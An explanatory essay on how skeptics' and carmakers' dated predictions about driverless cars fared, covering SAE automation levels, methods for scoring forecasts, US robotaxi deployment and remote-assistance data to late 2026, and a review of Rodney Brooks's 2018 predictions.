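# Skeptics' Dated Predictions About Driverless Cars and How They Fared

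## Automation levels, dated predictions and how to score them

A driverless car carries people or goods on the road without a human driving it. In the second half of the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies promised such cars within a few years. Skeptics, who included some roboticists, transport researchers and AI critics, publicly predicted that the cars would arrive later than the industry was promising at the time. One of them was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on January 1, 2018, he gave 2032 as the earliest year in which a major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even inside a restricted area. A month earlier, General Motors had told investors to expect a "commercial launch at scale" in big cities in 2019, with no human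 backup driver, according to AP's *GM to launch self-driving vehicles in big US cities in 2019*. Ford had promised a high-volume driverless vehicle for ride sharing in 2021, in a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted.

Those dates are 11 to 13 years apart. Deciding who was closer requires defining both a driverless taxi and a missed prediction, which is harder than it looks in each case.

### What counts as driverless

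SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the six levels usually used to describe driving automation. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3 the software does all the driving, but a human has to stay ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the software also does all the driving, and no human has to be ready to take over.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving within stated limits of place, weather, time of day or road type. The system must also bring the car to a safe stop, without relying on anyone, if a computer breaks down or the car is about to leave those limits. One example is a delivery vehicle that works only in one central business district. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go wherever and whenever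 a person of ordinary skill could drive, so a passenger could enter any destination on the mapped roads of the United States. Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver would have to as well.

Level 4 covers a very wide range of systems. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades, yet SAE International notes that a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology than these shuttles do. Taken literally, "Level 4 by 2021" was already true when it was predicted. Such a prediction is meaningful only if it specifies the conditions in which the car will drive itself.

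Confusing Level 4 with Level 5 can move a forecast by half a century. In June 2016, Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *What "Self-Driving" Cars Will Really Look Like* that cars able to drive in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until 2075, but that restricted Level 4 systems would probably appear within ten years. That October, the transit consultant Jarrett Walker recommended the article in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* and added that robotaxis (cars that passengers hire by app, with nobody in the driver's seat) require Level 5. Robotaxis need only Level 4 and a suitable part of a city, but anyone who combined the two statements would have expected none until the 2070s.

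That piece of a city is the service area. Ford's promise was limited to one: in January 2017, its chief executive described a car without pedals or steering wheel that would need no human control "in a predefined area" (Lui, *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*, 2017). Waymo, the robotaxi company that Google's parent Alphabet controls, had a driverless service covering 260 square miles between San Francisco and San Jose by November 2025. Its cars used freeways only on certain stretches and only for riders who had signed up for that (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 2026).

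When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, a safety monitor (an employee who rides along, ready to step in) sat in the front passenger seat. SAE's levels are no help in judging such a service, because they follow the manufacturer's design intent. A test car designed for Level 4 stays Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. That convention is reasonable for engineers, but for scoring predictions it makes more sense to look at who is sitting in the car.

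Remote assistance causes the most argument. It is advice or instructions that a distant human sends when a car meets a situation it cannot manage. Steering or braking the car from a distance in real time is classed separately, as remote driving. In SAE International's example, a Level 4 car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which staff answer requests from the car and the software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

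Relying on humans to confirm a car's decisions can cause delays. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. The requests piled up, the answers came late, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

Brooks doesn't count a car that sometimes needs such help as driverless, and writes that remote help "is not what level 4 promises". He is wrong about the text of the standard, since both of SAE's examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 cars. He has a stronger case when he recalls that people in 2018 understood a driverless car to be one that needed no further human input once it had a destination. The safety engineer Phil Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing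 that Waymo's remote staff fill a driving role. Waymo had called the information they provide just one additional input to the software. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, according to a letter to a US senator summarized in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but they had done so only in training.

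Under the standard, a car is Level 3 if it depends on a remote human, even occasionally, to reach safety when something fails, and Level 4 if it can reach safety by itself and the human only helps it finish the trip. Applying this test takes detailed knowledge of how the system behaves when it fails, which outsiders mostly lack.

Everyday language is even less precise. SAE advises against the word "self-driving" because some people use it for a car with no driver aboard and others for any car whose software does part of the driving. In the 2016 article, Shladover complained that marketers chose wording that could be read in many ways. When the head of Nissan spoke of automated cars on the road by 2020, Shladover supposed that many listeners pictured Level 5, which he said nobody expected by then. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues studied how car users, manufacturers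 and policymakers work with SAE's levels. They found a gap between the clarity the scale is meant to provide and what people understand by it, but concluded that a clearly better scale would be hard to design.

### Four forms of dated prediction

A dated prediction specifies an event and a year, so that someone can later mark it right or wrong. A forecaster can use the year in four ways, each of which can go wrong differently. The examples in the table are invented.

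| Form | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Single year | "Robotaxis will open in Boston in 2030" | An opening in any other year |
| Lower bound | "No earlier than 2030" | An opening in 2029 or before |
| Upper bound | "By 2030" | No opening by the end of 2030 |
| Probability | "A 30% chance by the end of 2030" | No single result, unless the stated chance is 0% or 100%; a long run of results can count against the forecaster |

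People turn one form of prediction into another without noticing. Shladover used to tell audiences that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, which is a lower bound. Others began to quote him as predicting it *in* 2040. He then changed the date to 2075 and added that it could come sooner, "But not by much." That is nearly a single-year prediction, but he didn't specify the margin, so it is unclear whether Level 5 arriving in 2065 would refute it.

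Brooks was more careful about form, labeling his predictions NET (no earlier than a year), BY (by a year) or NIML (not in my lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050). Under the rules in *Predictions Scorecard*, NET 2019 is correct if the event did not happen in 2018 or earlier, and BY 2018 is correct if it happened in 2018. His taxi prediction, NET 2032, therefore fails only if a qualifying service opens before January 1, 2032, and is correct even if one never opens.

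This makes a lower bound a safe prediction. In 2018 Brooks also wrote that people would not use cargo landed ahead of them on Mars before 2032, or have a permanent colony there before 2036. By July 2026 he thought those dates wildly optimistic. But he had framed them as lower bounds, so in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he said he expected to check them off as "not wrong" when those years arrived. A scoring method that passes a date its own author considers badly off doesn't measure how close the date was.

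The extreme lower bound is "never", and anyone who says it will be right every year until the event happens. Suppose a man who knows nothing about cars predicts every January, starting in 2011, that no robotaxi service will open that year. If the first one opens in 2025, 14 of his 15 predictions (93%) will have been correct.

A skeptic's lower bound can still be worth something, depending on what other people expected at the time. When General Motors is telling investors to expect a launch in 2019, a skeptic who says "not before 2032" takes a real risk, because if the company delivers on time, the skeptic is wrong by 13 years. A bound earns credit for the years in which informed people thought the event likely and it didn't happen, and very little for years in which nobody expected it. Bounds that beat the same promise can also differ greatly in quality. If a service opens in 2024, the skeptic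 who said "not before 2022" was right and the one who said "not before 2075" was wrong by half a century, though both were right to doubt 2019.

Upper bounds have the opposite weakness, because an event that happens early can't refute them. They fail only when the deadline passes, so a company that promises driverless cars by 2021 can be proved wrong in 2022, while one that promises them "eventually" never can. A prediction with both an earliest and a latest date can be wrong in either direction. Brooks gave both dates for a few events, including a major city banning human-driven cars and parking from a sizable district, which he predicted would happen no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

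### Scoring

Scoring a prediction requires resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened. The criteria for a robotaxi prediction might be that by December 31, 2030, any adult can pay for a ride in Boston between any two addresses within an area of at least 20 square miles, with no employee in the car, and that remote advice is allowed but remote steering is not. Without the rule about remote advice and steering, two honest people could observe the same car and score the prediction differently.

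Brooks promised to be precise, but he admitted that full precision was almost impossible and foresaw that people would claim his events had already happened. He wrote that his milestones meant "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations, which is a demanding condition, since a service can carry many passengers at a loss. By January 2025 he was noting that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted", but he objected that there were humans in the loop. His 2018 taxi entry had no rule about remote staff, so it doesn't settle whether that objection counts.

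Once the events have resolved, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that came out right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results: of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

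Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Forecasters average it over all their predictions, and lower is better.

Suppose ten companies each promise a driverless service by a certain year, and two deliver. Ann gave every promise a 20% chance, so her calibration is perfect. She scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on each success and 0.2² = 0.04 on each failure, for an average of 0.16. Bob believed the companies and gave each an 80% chance, so his average is 0.52. Carl said flatly that none would deliver, which amounts to giving each a 0% chance. He scores 1 on each of the two successes and 0 on each of the eight failures, for an average of 0.20.

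As yes-or-no predictions, Ann's and Carl's are identical. Both doubted all ten companies and were right about eight. Carl's Brier score is worse because he left no room for error. He still did better than someone answering 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25, and much better than Bob. Someone who gave the two successful companies 90% and the rest 10% would have beaten all three with a score of 0.01.

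Ten such promises also amount to fewer than ten separate tests, because the companies rely on similar sensors and software. A single unsolved problem can make most of the promises fail together, and a forecaster who judged that one problem correctly will look right many times over.

Scoring of this kind needs probabilities, and most of the skeptics gave none. "No earlier than 2032" could come from someone who is 60% sure or from someone who is 99% sure. If a service opens early, the Brier penalty is 0.36 at 60% and 0.98 at 99%. A scorer who fills in the missing probability is grading his own guess. Shladover's "not by much" also lacks a probability, as do the companies' promises. General Motors, for example, said what it expected but not how strongly it expected it. Nobody can strictly test either side's calibration from such statements, but one can check whether each date held, in which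 direction it missed and by how many years.

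## What driverless services had done by late 2026

Readers can check those dates against the table, which lists the main events in the United States and shows what opened, where and to whom. A company usually opens in a new city to people on a waiting list first and to everyone later, so one service can have two opening dates many months apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in suburbs of Phoenix |
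| June 2022 | Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, receives California's first permit to charge for driverless rides, which it uses in San Francisco |
| August 2023 | Waymo receives the same kind of permit for San Francisco |
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise |
| June 2024 | Waymo lets anyone ride in San Francisco |
| December 2024 | General Motors gives up Cruise's robotaxi business |
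| June 2025 | Waymo opens in Atlanta, its fifth city; Tesla starts in Austin with safety monitors |
| September 2025 | Zoox, which Amazon owns, opens to the public in Las Vegas |
| February 2026 | Waymo opens in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando and now has ten cities |
| August 2026 | Tesla's Austin fleet appears to be running without safety monitors |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens in Denver, San Diego and Tampa and now has 14 cities |

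For a long time Phoenix was an exception. Before December 2022, driverless passenger services across California averaged fewer than 10,000 miles per three-month reporting period, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They passed one million miles in the fall of 2023. From July to September 2026, Waymo alone drove 33.3 million miles in the state, according to commission data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). At the end of 2022 there was very little evidence against the skeptics' predictions outside Phoenix, and most of the evidence now available is less than three years old.

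Cruise was the first company that California allowed to charge for driverless rides, and it kept that permission for 16 months. In August 2023, it halved its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which pinned her underneath. According to Fortune (2023), California officials said that the company left out key facts about the crash, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the fleet. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Its parent company, General Motors, which had promised a launch in 2019, stopped funding robotaxis in 2024.

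Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco has several possible opening dates. In a letter to the commission, Waymo (2024) wrote that it had received a permit in November 2022 to give the public driverless rides and another in August 2023 to charge for them. By January 2024 it was giving tens of thousands of paid rides a week, but it didn't open to everyone until June. Someone who predicted "a driverless taxi service in San Francisco by 2023" would be right or wrong depending on whether a service with a waiting list counts.

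Tesla's start date for driverless service is the least certain. On August 20, 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*, reported unsupervised driving only as a possibility. Two weeks later Tesla was claiming one million unsupervised miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Waymo, at its summer pace, covered that distance in California in less than three days. At the time of Tesla's claim, Texas had 420 autonomous Tesla vehicles on its register, including 45 Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel.

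### Cities, cars and rides

In February 2026, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put the company's total at ten "metro areas". In September, its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 "cities". The two totals are comparable because the 11 service cities Quartz (2026) listed in July and the three added in September are all in different metropolitan areas. On the day of the September launch, the blogger Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas, which seems to be one too few.

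Critics point out that Waymo serves only part of each city, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) acknowledges. Bloomberg estimates, according to Herger, that the service areas cover about 50 square miles in Dallas and Houston and about 350 in Phoenix. At the end of October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's filings are a poor guide to the size of the service area. The area in them more than tripled over the summer, to 18 counties, after the commission approved an expansion, but Waymo says it will carry out that expansion gradually.

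The cars are spread even less evenly than the cities. By the same Bloomberg estimates, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. More than half of the fleet was in California. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet grew from 3,000 in February to roughly 4,000 in October. It also cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Both targets are dated promises, and it makes sense to treat them as cautiously as Ford's and General Motors'.

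The number of rides is the best measure of whether the public has a service, and California has the most detailed figures. These monthly totals for Waymo through the end of 2025 come from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the state's filings, and the September 2026 figure comes from Hubbard.

| Month | Waymo rides in California |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 72,595 |
| December 2024 | 541,378 |
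| December 2025 | 1,257,187 |
| September 2026 | 1,528,823 |

The number of rides multiplied by more than seven in 2024 and by 2.3 in 2025, then rose 22% in the first nine months of 2026. Rides averaged about 357,000 a week in September.

Waymo's February figure was over 400,000 rides a week nationwide, and one of its chief executives expected more than a million by the end of the year. California supplied about three-quarters of the rides in February, and if it still did in September, the national total was about 470,000. If each car was still giving as many rides as in February, a fleet of 4,000 would have given about 530,000. From these two rough estimates, half a million a week is a fair guess. The title of Herger's post raises the possibility of 4 million trips a month, or more than 900,000 a week, but that is hard to believe when California had over half of the cars and was supplying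 357,000.

It isn't clear that all of this growth is healthy. In the summer quarter Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the spring but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of its miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that they may have been spread out inefficiently while freeways were partly closed to them. Empty miles matter a lot for predictions like Brooks's, which require a business that can cover its own costs, but not for predictions only about whether people can get a ride.

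China had robotaxis on a similar scale. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the world's fleet in 2025 at 8,000 cars in around 20 cities, more than double the year before. Most commercial services were in China and the United States, though Dubai and Abu Dhabi had some too. The main Chinese operators were Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. Since Waymo had only 3,000 cars in early 2026, Chinese companies probably ran more than half of the world's robotaxis then. Their cars were also cheaper. Baidu said in 2025 that it could build one for under $30,000, while Waymo's cost around $70,000. In both countries a robotaxi ride still cost more than an ordinary ride-hailing trip, although the gap had narrowed.

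### What had not happened

Nobody had built a Level 5 car. The IEA describes such cars as "not currently in sight", and the companies that had removed the driver operated only within limited territories. Adding more cities doesn't turn a Level 4 service into Level 5, because the car still can't take a passenger to an arbitrary address between those cities.

Private buyers also could not get a car that drives itself without supervision. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed at the same time, up from less than 1% ten years earlier, but their drivers must be ready to take over at any instant. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also needs constant human supervision. Carmakers were retreating from Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car asks for help. Mercedes-Benz was the first to offer such a system, in 2021. It worked on certain motorways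 in Germany and the United States, in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 kilometers per hour, and gave the driver ten seconds' warning. In early 2026 the company dropped it from its updated model, and BMW was reportedly planning to do the same. China, by contrast, issued its first local permits for two Level 3 models in 2025.

By late 2026 driverless taxis existed, but driverless cars that people could buy did not. A taxi company's control over its fleet helps explain the difference. The company picks the streets, watches every car, sends out staff when one gets stuck, and can call the whole fleet back. A carmaker that sells to the public has none of this control, and its customers drive wherever they like. A 2016 prediction about "driverless cars" could have meant either product.

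Driverless services also did not yet run routinely in heavy snow. In February, Waymo's list of conditions its cars could handle included bright sun, sudden downpours and freezing temperatures, but not snow. Thirteen of its 14 cities seldom get much snow. Denver does, but public rides began there only on September 1, 2026, so the public service there had not yet been through a full winter.

### The power cut and the freeway pause

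Waymo's worst day in San Francisco was December 20, 2025, when the power went out. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the commission that the outage affected nearly a third of the city and that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first five hours. Around 5 p.m. they began requesting confirmation much more often than usual. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

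Over those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Emergency workers moved two of the cars. The count overstates the number of stops caused by dark signals, because it also includes cars stuck in general congestion.

This fault would have been hard to discover with a few test cars, because requesting confirmation before crossing a doubtful intersection was sensible for each car and became a problem only when hundreds did it at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark areas without power so that cars send fewer of them. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and territory, arguing that more cars bring more systemic risk. That seems right, and a service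 that works with 1,000 cars may not work with 20,000.

Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and began a gradual return at the end of July, more than two months later. Hubbard gives no reason for the halt but describes its likely effect on ridership. Waymo's California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to 315,000 in June and around 288,000 in July and August, before jumping to 357,000 in September. The timing is consistent with the freeway halt causing the drop but doesn't prove it. Average trips were longer in the summer quarter than in May, even though the cars used freeways for only part of the quarter, so something else was also changing.

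The pause makes some predictions hard to score. A prediction about driverless taxis on freeways could have come true in late 2025, stopped being true in the spring of 2026 and come true again that summer. Most dated predictions don't specify how long a service has to last. Cruise is an even harder case, since it sold driverless rides in San Francisco and then shut down.

The crash record did not worsen with either setback. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the summer quarter, down from 291 in the spring. These counts include any contact, however minor. The summer rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the commission has published such figures.

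### How often the cars need human help

Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance from July to September 2026, according to Hubbard. The rates are:

33,300,000 miles ÷ 161,824 stops ≈ 206 miles per stop

161,824 stops ÷ 4,080,000 rides ≈ 0.04 stops per ride, or 4 per 100 rides

Riders would have noticed fewer stops than that, because the cars were empty for almost half of their miles. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so if stops are equally likely on any mile, about 2 rides in 100 had one. The rate per mile was the same as in the spring quarter, so Waymo's cars did not get visibly better at avoiding these stops over that half-year.

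The commission's decision defines a stoppage event as one in which a car stops, can't proceed without help from a remote agent or someone who walks up to it, and stays where it is for a minimum time. The minimum is 30 seconds in the monthly fleet totals and two minutes in the detailed reports on single incidents. Hubbard doesn't specify which minimum applies to the 161,824. Waiting at a red light, yielding and picking up passengers don't count as stoppage events.

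This definition leaves out a lot of remote help. It doesn't count a case where a car stops, requests help and gets an answer in ten seconds, or advice to a car that is still moving. Remote help must therefore be more frequent than once per 206 miles, perhaps much more. However, some of the cars may not have needed the help they got. Waymo argues in its filing on the power cut that nobody can be certain without an expert review of each stop.

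Cruise's figures from 2023 aren't directly comparable with Waymo's, because Cruise counted every remote assistance session, including the many that its cars started before it was clear that they needed help. Vogt said that Cruise's cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. If the two companies' numbers measured the same thing, Waymo's cars in 2026 would be going 40 to 50 times as far between requests. But if Waymo's agents resolve nine out of ten requests too quickly for the stop to count, its cars would be asking for help about every 20 miles, or going four to five times as far between requests as Cruise's did.

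Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Waymo's February 2026 disclosure works out to one for every 43, but that counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. It is fairer to compare staff time with miles driven. With about 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo used 11,760 agent hours a week to drive over 4 million miles, or about 340 miles per agent hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles per hour, each agent was covering about 23 moving cars. If Cruise was also counting only cars on the road, the two companies' staffing was not very different.

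This arithmetic also suggests that the official stops are a small part of what the agents do. At one stop per 206 miles, an agent would handle fewer than two an hour. A company needs some spare capacity, as the power cut showed, but I doubt that Waymo employs people around the clock to answer two questions an hour. Cruise's assistants were much busier. With 15 to 20 cars each getting help 2% to 4% of the time, one assistant would have been occupied for 30% to 80% of every hour. Waymo's agents probably also answer many quick requests that never become reportable stops, so my guess of nine in ten above could easily be too low.

 

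In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless car companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla did disclose that its staff can go beyond advising a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Remote staff can affect what a car does in traffic, and their advice can also be wrong. The companies told the senator's office that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

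Before California collected data on stops, people often judged progress by disengagement reports. California requires companies that test cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver takes over, or the software hands back control, because of a failure or for safety. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or fewer than one every 28,000 miles. But an anonymous former remote operator at Waymo reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the system and intervene around 30 times a day. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out this discrepancy in a letter to the companies and said the reason for it was unclear.

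Part of the reason may be that the two figures are counts of different events. In the official reports, a disengagement happens when control passes to the person in the test car. A remote agent who tells a waiting car it may go around a parked truck doesn't take control, so there is no disengagement to report. Companies also choose where to test, and a low number can come from easy streets as well as from good software. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, so a car that would once have produced a disengagement now stops and waits for help.

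Comparing 28,000 miles in 2020 with 206 miles in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the cars got worse. California's rules have begun to adapt to the change. The California DMV (2026) now requires companies with driverless cars in regular service to file quarterly reports on "vehicle immobilizations", in addition to collision reports.

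## Rodney Brooks's 2018 predictions and his yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks has often ridden in driverless cars, whose arrival he tried to date. Brooks (2024) reports taking almost forty rides with Cruise in 2023, and in 2025 he took two dozen with Waymo. He also knows the robot business. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recounts that he joined MIT's faculty in 1984, ran its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, and started companies including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. By January 2018, iRobot had delivered more than 20 million floor-cleaning robots.

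He published his predictions that month because he thought that people who made wild claims about AI faced no consequences for being wrong. To hold himself to a higher standard, he promised to review the list every January 1 until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He would leave the original post unchanged, typos included, and write his comments in a separate column. He has kept to that schedule. In July 2026 he dropped the long tables because few of the dates were still ahead, but he plans to continue the yearly reviews.

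### How he marks himself

Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) explains his color scheme. Green means that a date held. Red means that the event came sooner than he predicted, so he was too pessimistic, and blue means that he was too optimistic. A lighter blue marks a lower bound that held but was badly off, because the event still hasn't happened years later.

In January 2025, Brooks added a mark called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard. He uses it when something he expected much later seems to have happened, but people are helping the machine out of sight, so in his view the companies haven't delivered what they promised (Brooks, 2025). In the same scorecard, he wrote for the first time that San Francisco had a taxi service that looked like the one he had dated to 2032. Under his older rules, he would have had to mark that entry red.

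Most skeptics did not say how sure they were, but Brooks once did. In the comments under his 2018 post, a reader connected with the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether his dates were when he gave an event a 50% chance. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before his NET dates. He may not have meant the figure literally, because in another reply on the same page he said he was sure he would be wrong about many things.

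### Why he expected delays

Brooks's main argument in 2018 was that people underestimate how long it takes to get from a working demonstration to wide use. He sorted technologies by how far they had come. Something that nobody had yet shown in a laboratory was a very long way off, and something that existed only as a prototype was still a long way off. A technology might arrive fairly soon only if versions of it were already in wide use and the remaining work was mostly improvement, and even then customers might not want it.

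His favorite example was IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996 because the old system was going to run out. Although no technical obstacle stood in its way, it still carried only 2% to 20% of traffic at the end of 2017, depending on the type. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010.

Driverless cars had been at the prototype stage for a long time. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 12 miles on a public freeway at 56 miles per hour with people inside. Brooks wrote that researchers spent the next thirty years improving the driving but did very little work on how a car picks people up, drops them off or deals with a passenger who can't drive it. Sensors were too expensive, and nobody had settled the rules on liability.

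He also worried about edge cases, the rare situations that a system isn't prepared for. In 2017 he wrote about temporary signs, streets that nobody can get through without technically breaking the law, and police officers and tow-truck drivers who expect to talk to a driver. He was right that the cars would be delayed, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) he concedes that fairly common features of city and freeway driving had held them up before his edge cases came into play.

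The delays also led him to expect that cities would make room for driverless cars with special lanes, marked stops and districts closed to human drivers, and that the cars would spread from there. When a reader pointed out how quickly mobile phones had been adopted, he answered that phones could spread alongside the old network, but a city has a fixed amount of street and would have to take some of it from other users, which he expected to involve a slow and ugly fight.

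### The list

The table condenses his driverless-car entries. The third column gives his verdict or latest remark, with its year, and the last column gives an assessment based only on the entry's wording.

| Event | Date | His verdict or remark | By the plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public freeway lane only for cars in "truly driverless mode" | NET 2021 | "Technically correct" (2021), then too optimistic (2022) | Right |
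| A lane where such cars communicate and drive faster and closer together than people may | NET 2024 | Right (2024) | Right |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022, later given as NET 2021 | Right (2022) | Right, if a suburb of Phoenix is not a major city |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 (2025) | Right |
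| Driverless package delivery vehicles in very restricted parts of a major US city | NET 2023 | No sign of it (2022) | Probably right; depends on whether trials count |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves, with no people inside | NET 2023 | "Pretty safe" (2022) | Right |
| Such taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early (2026) | Open, very likely right |
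| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing (2025) | Wrong |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | None yet | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Earliest date safe, latest in "grave danger" (2026) | Open |

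Brooks's predictions about the freeway lanes and the garage deserve little credit, as he came to admit. He had assumed that other people would see these as the quickest way to get some automation onto the road. Instead, companies pursued cars that needed no help from the road, and by 2022 he was sure that neither the reserved lane nor the garage would happen because nobody was working on them. He asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something nobody was attempting would not happen soon, and he changed his grade for the freeway lane prediction from a success to an error of optimism.

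Brooks's prediction about package delivery is harder to score. At the start of 2022, he knew of food delivery robots on campuses but no vehicles delivering packages on city streets. The most likely counterexample is Nuro, which said by late 2020 that it had tested driverless vehicles, each too small to hold a person, on California roads. But those were tests, and Brooks had ruled out demonstrations in his 2018 introduction.

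Brooks expected only one event on the list to happen by a certain year, the closing of part of a city to human drivers, and that prediction is going badly. In July 2026 he wrote that no city, except possibly Singapore, had given the idea any thought. His text gives the deadline as 2032, but the table beside it has 2031, the year he gave in 2018. The Cambridgeport entry concerns a neighborhood where he lived when he wrote the list. Most of its streets were one-way with effectively a single lane, and delivery vans often blocked them.

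### The taxis with fixed stops

The date of this entry changed without explanation. It was NET 2022 in the original post and in the scorecards for 2020 and 2021, but NET 2021 from January 2022 on. Brooks has written that he never altered that column, so this is probably a copying mistake. It doesn't affect the result, because the only service that could have refuted either date opened to the public in October 2020, before both. That was Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and whether the prediction held depends on whether it counts.

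Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) lists his reasons for rejecting the Chandler service, which then had 1,500 monthly users and was open only to people Waymo had approved. Chandler was the 84th largest city in the country, and most Americans would not call it major. The cars did not run in the rain, and a remote human watched every ride. The complaint about rain is odd because the entry explicitly allowed limits on weather. His point about the city is enough for the prediction to hold, although Chandler would have counted toward his later entry about the 100 biggest cities.

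In January 2022, Brooks marked the entry as correct and added that it would probably turn out to have been "wildly optimistic". Five months later, Cruise received its permit to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though its early service shut down at any hint of fog. Read literally, the prediction's lower bound was exact, because the event happened in the first year he had allowed. It may be the best prediction on his list, but he refuses credit for it. In January 2024, after learning how much remote help Cruise's cars got, he wrote in capital letters that the service was not driverless.

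Brooks's ten-city prediction was almost as accurate. Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 and reached ten in February 2026, about a year after his earliest date. The match is only partial because his prediction required cars that people would also drive themselves at other times. Tesla had been promoting that idea to its customers, and Brooks later wrote that he had fallen for the hype.

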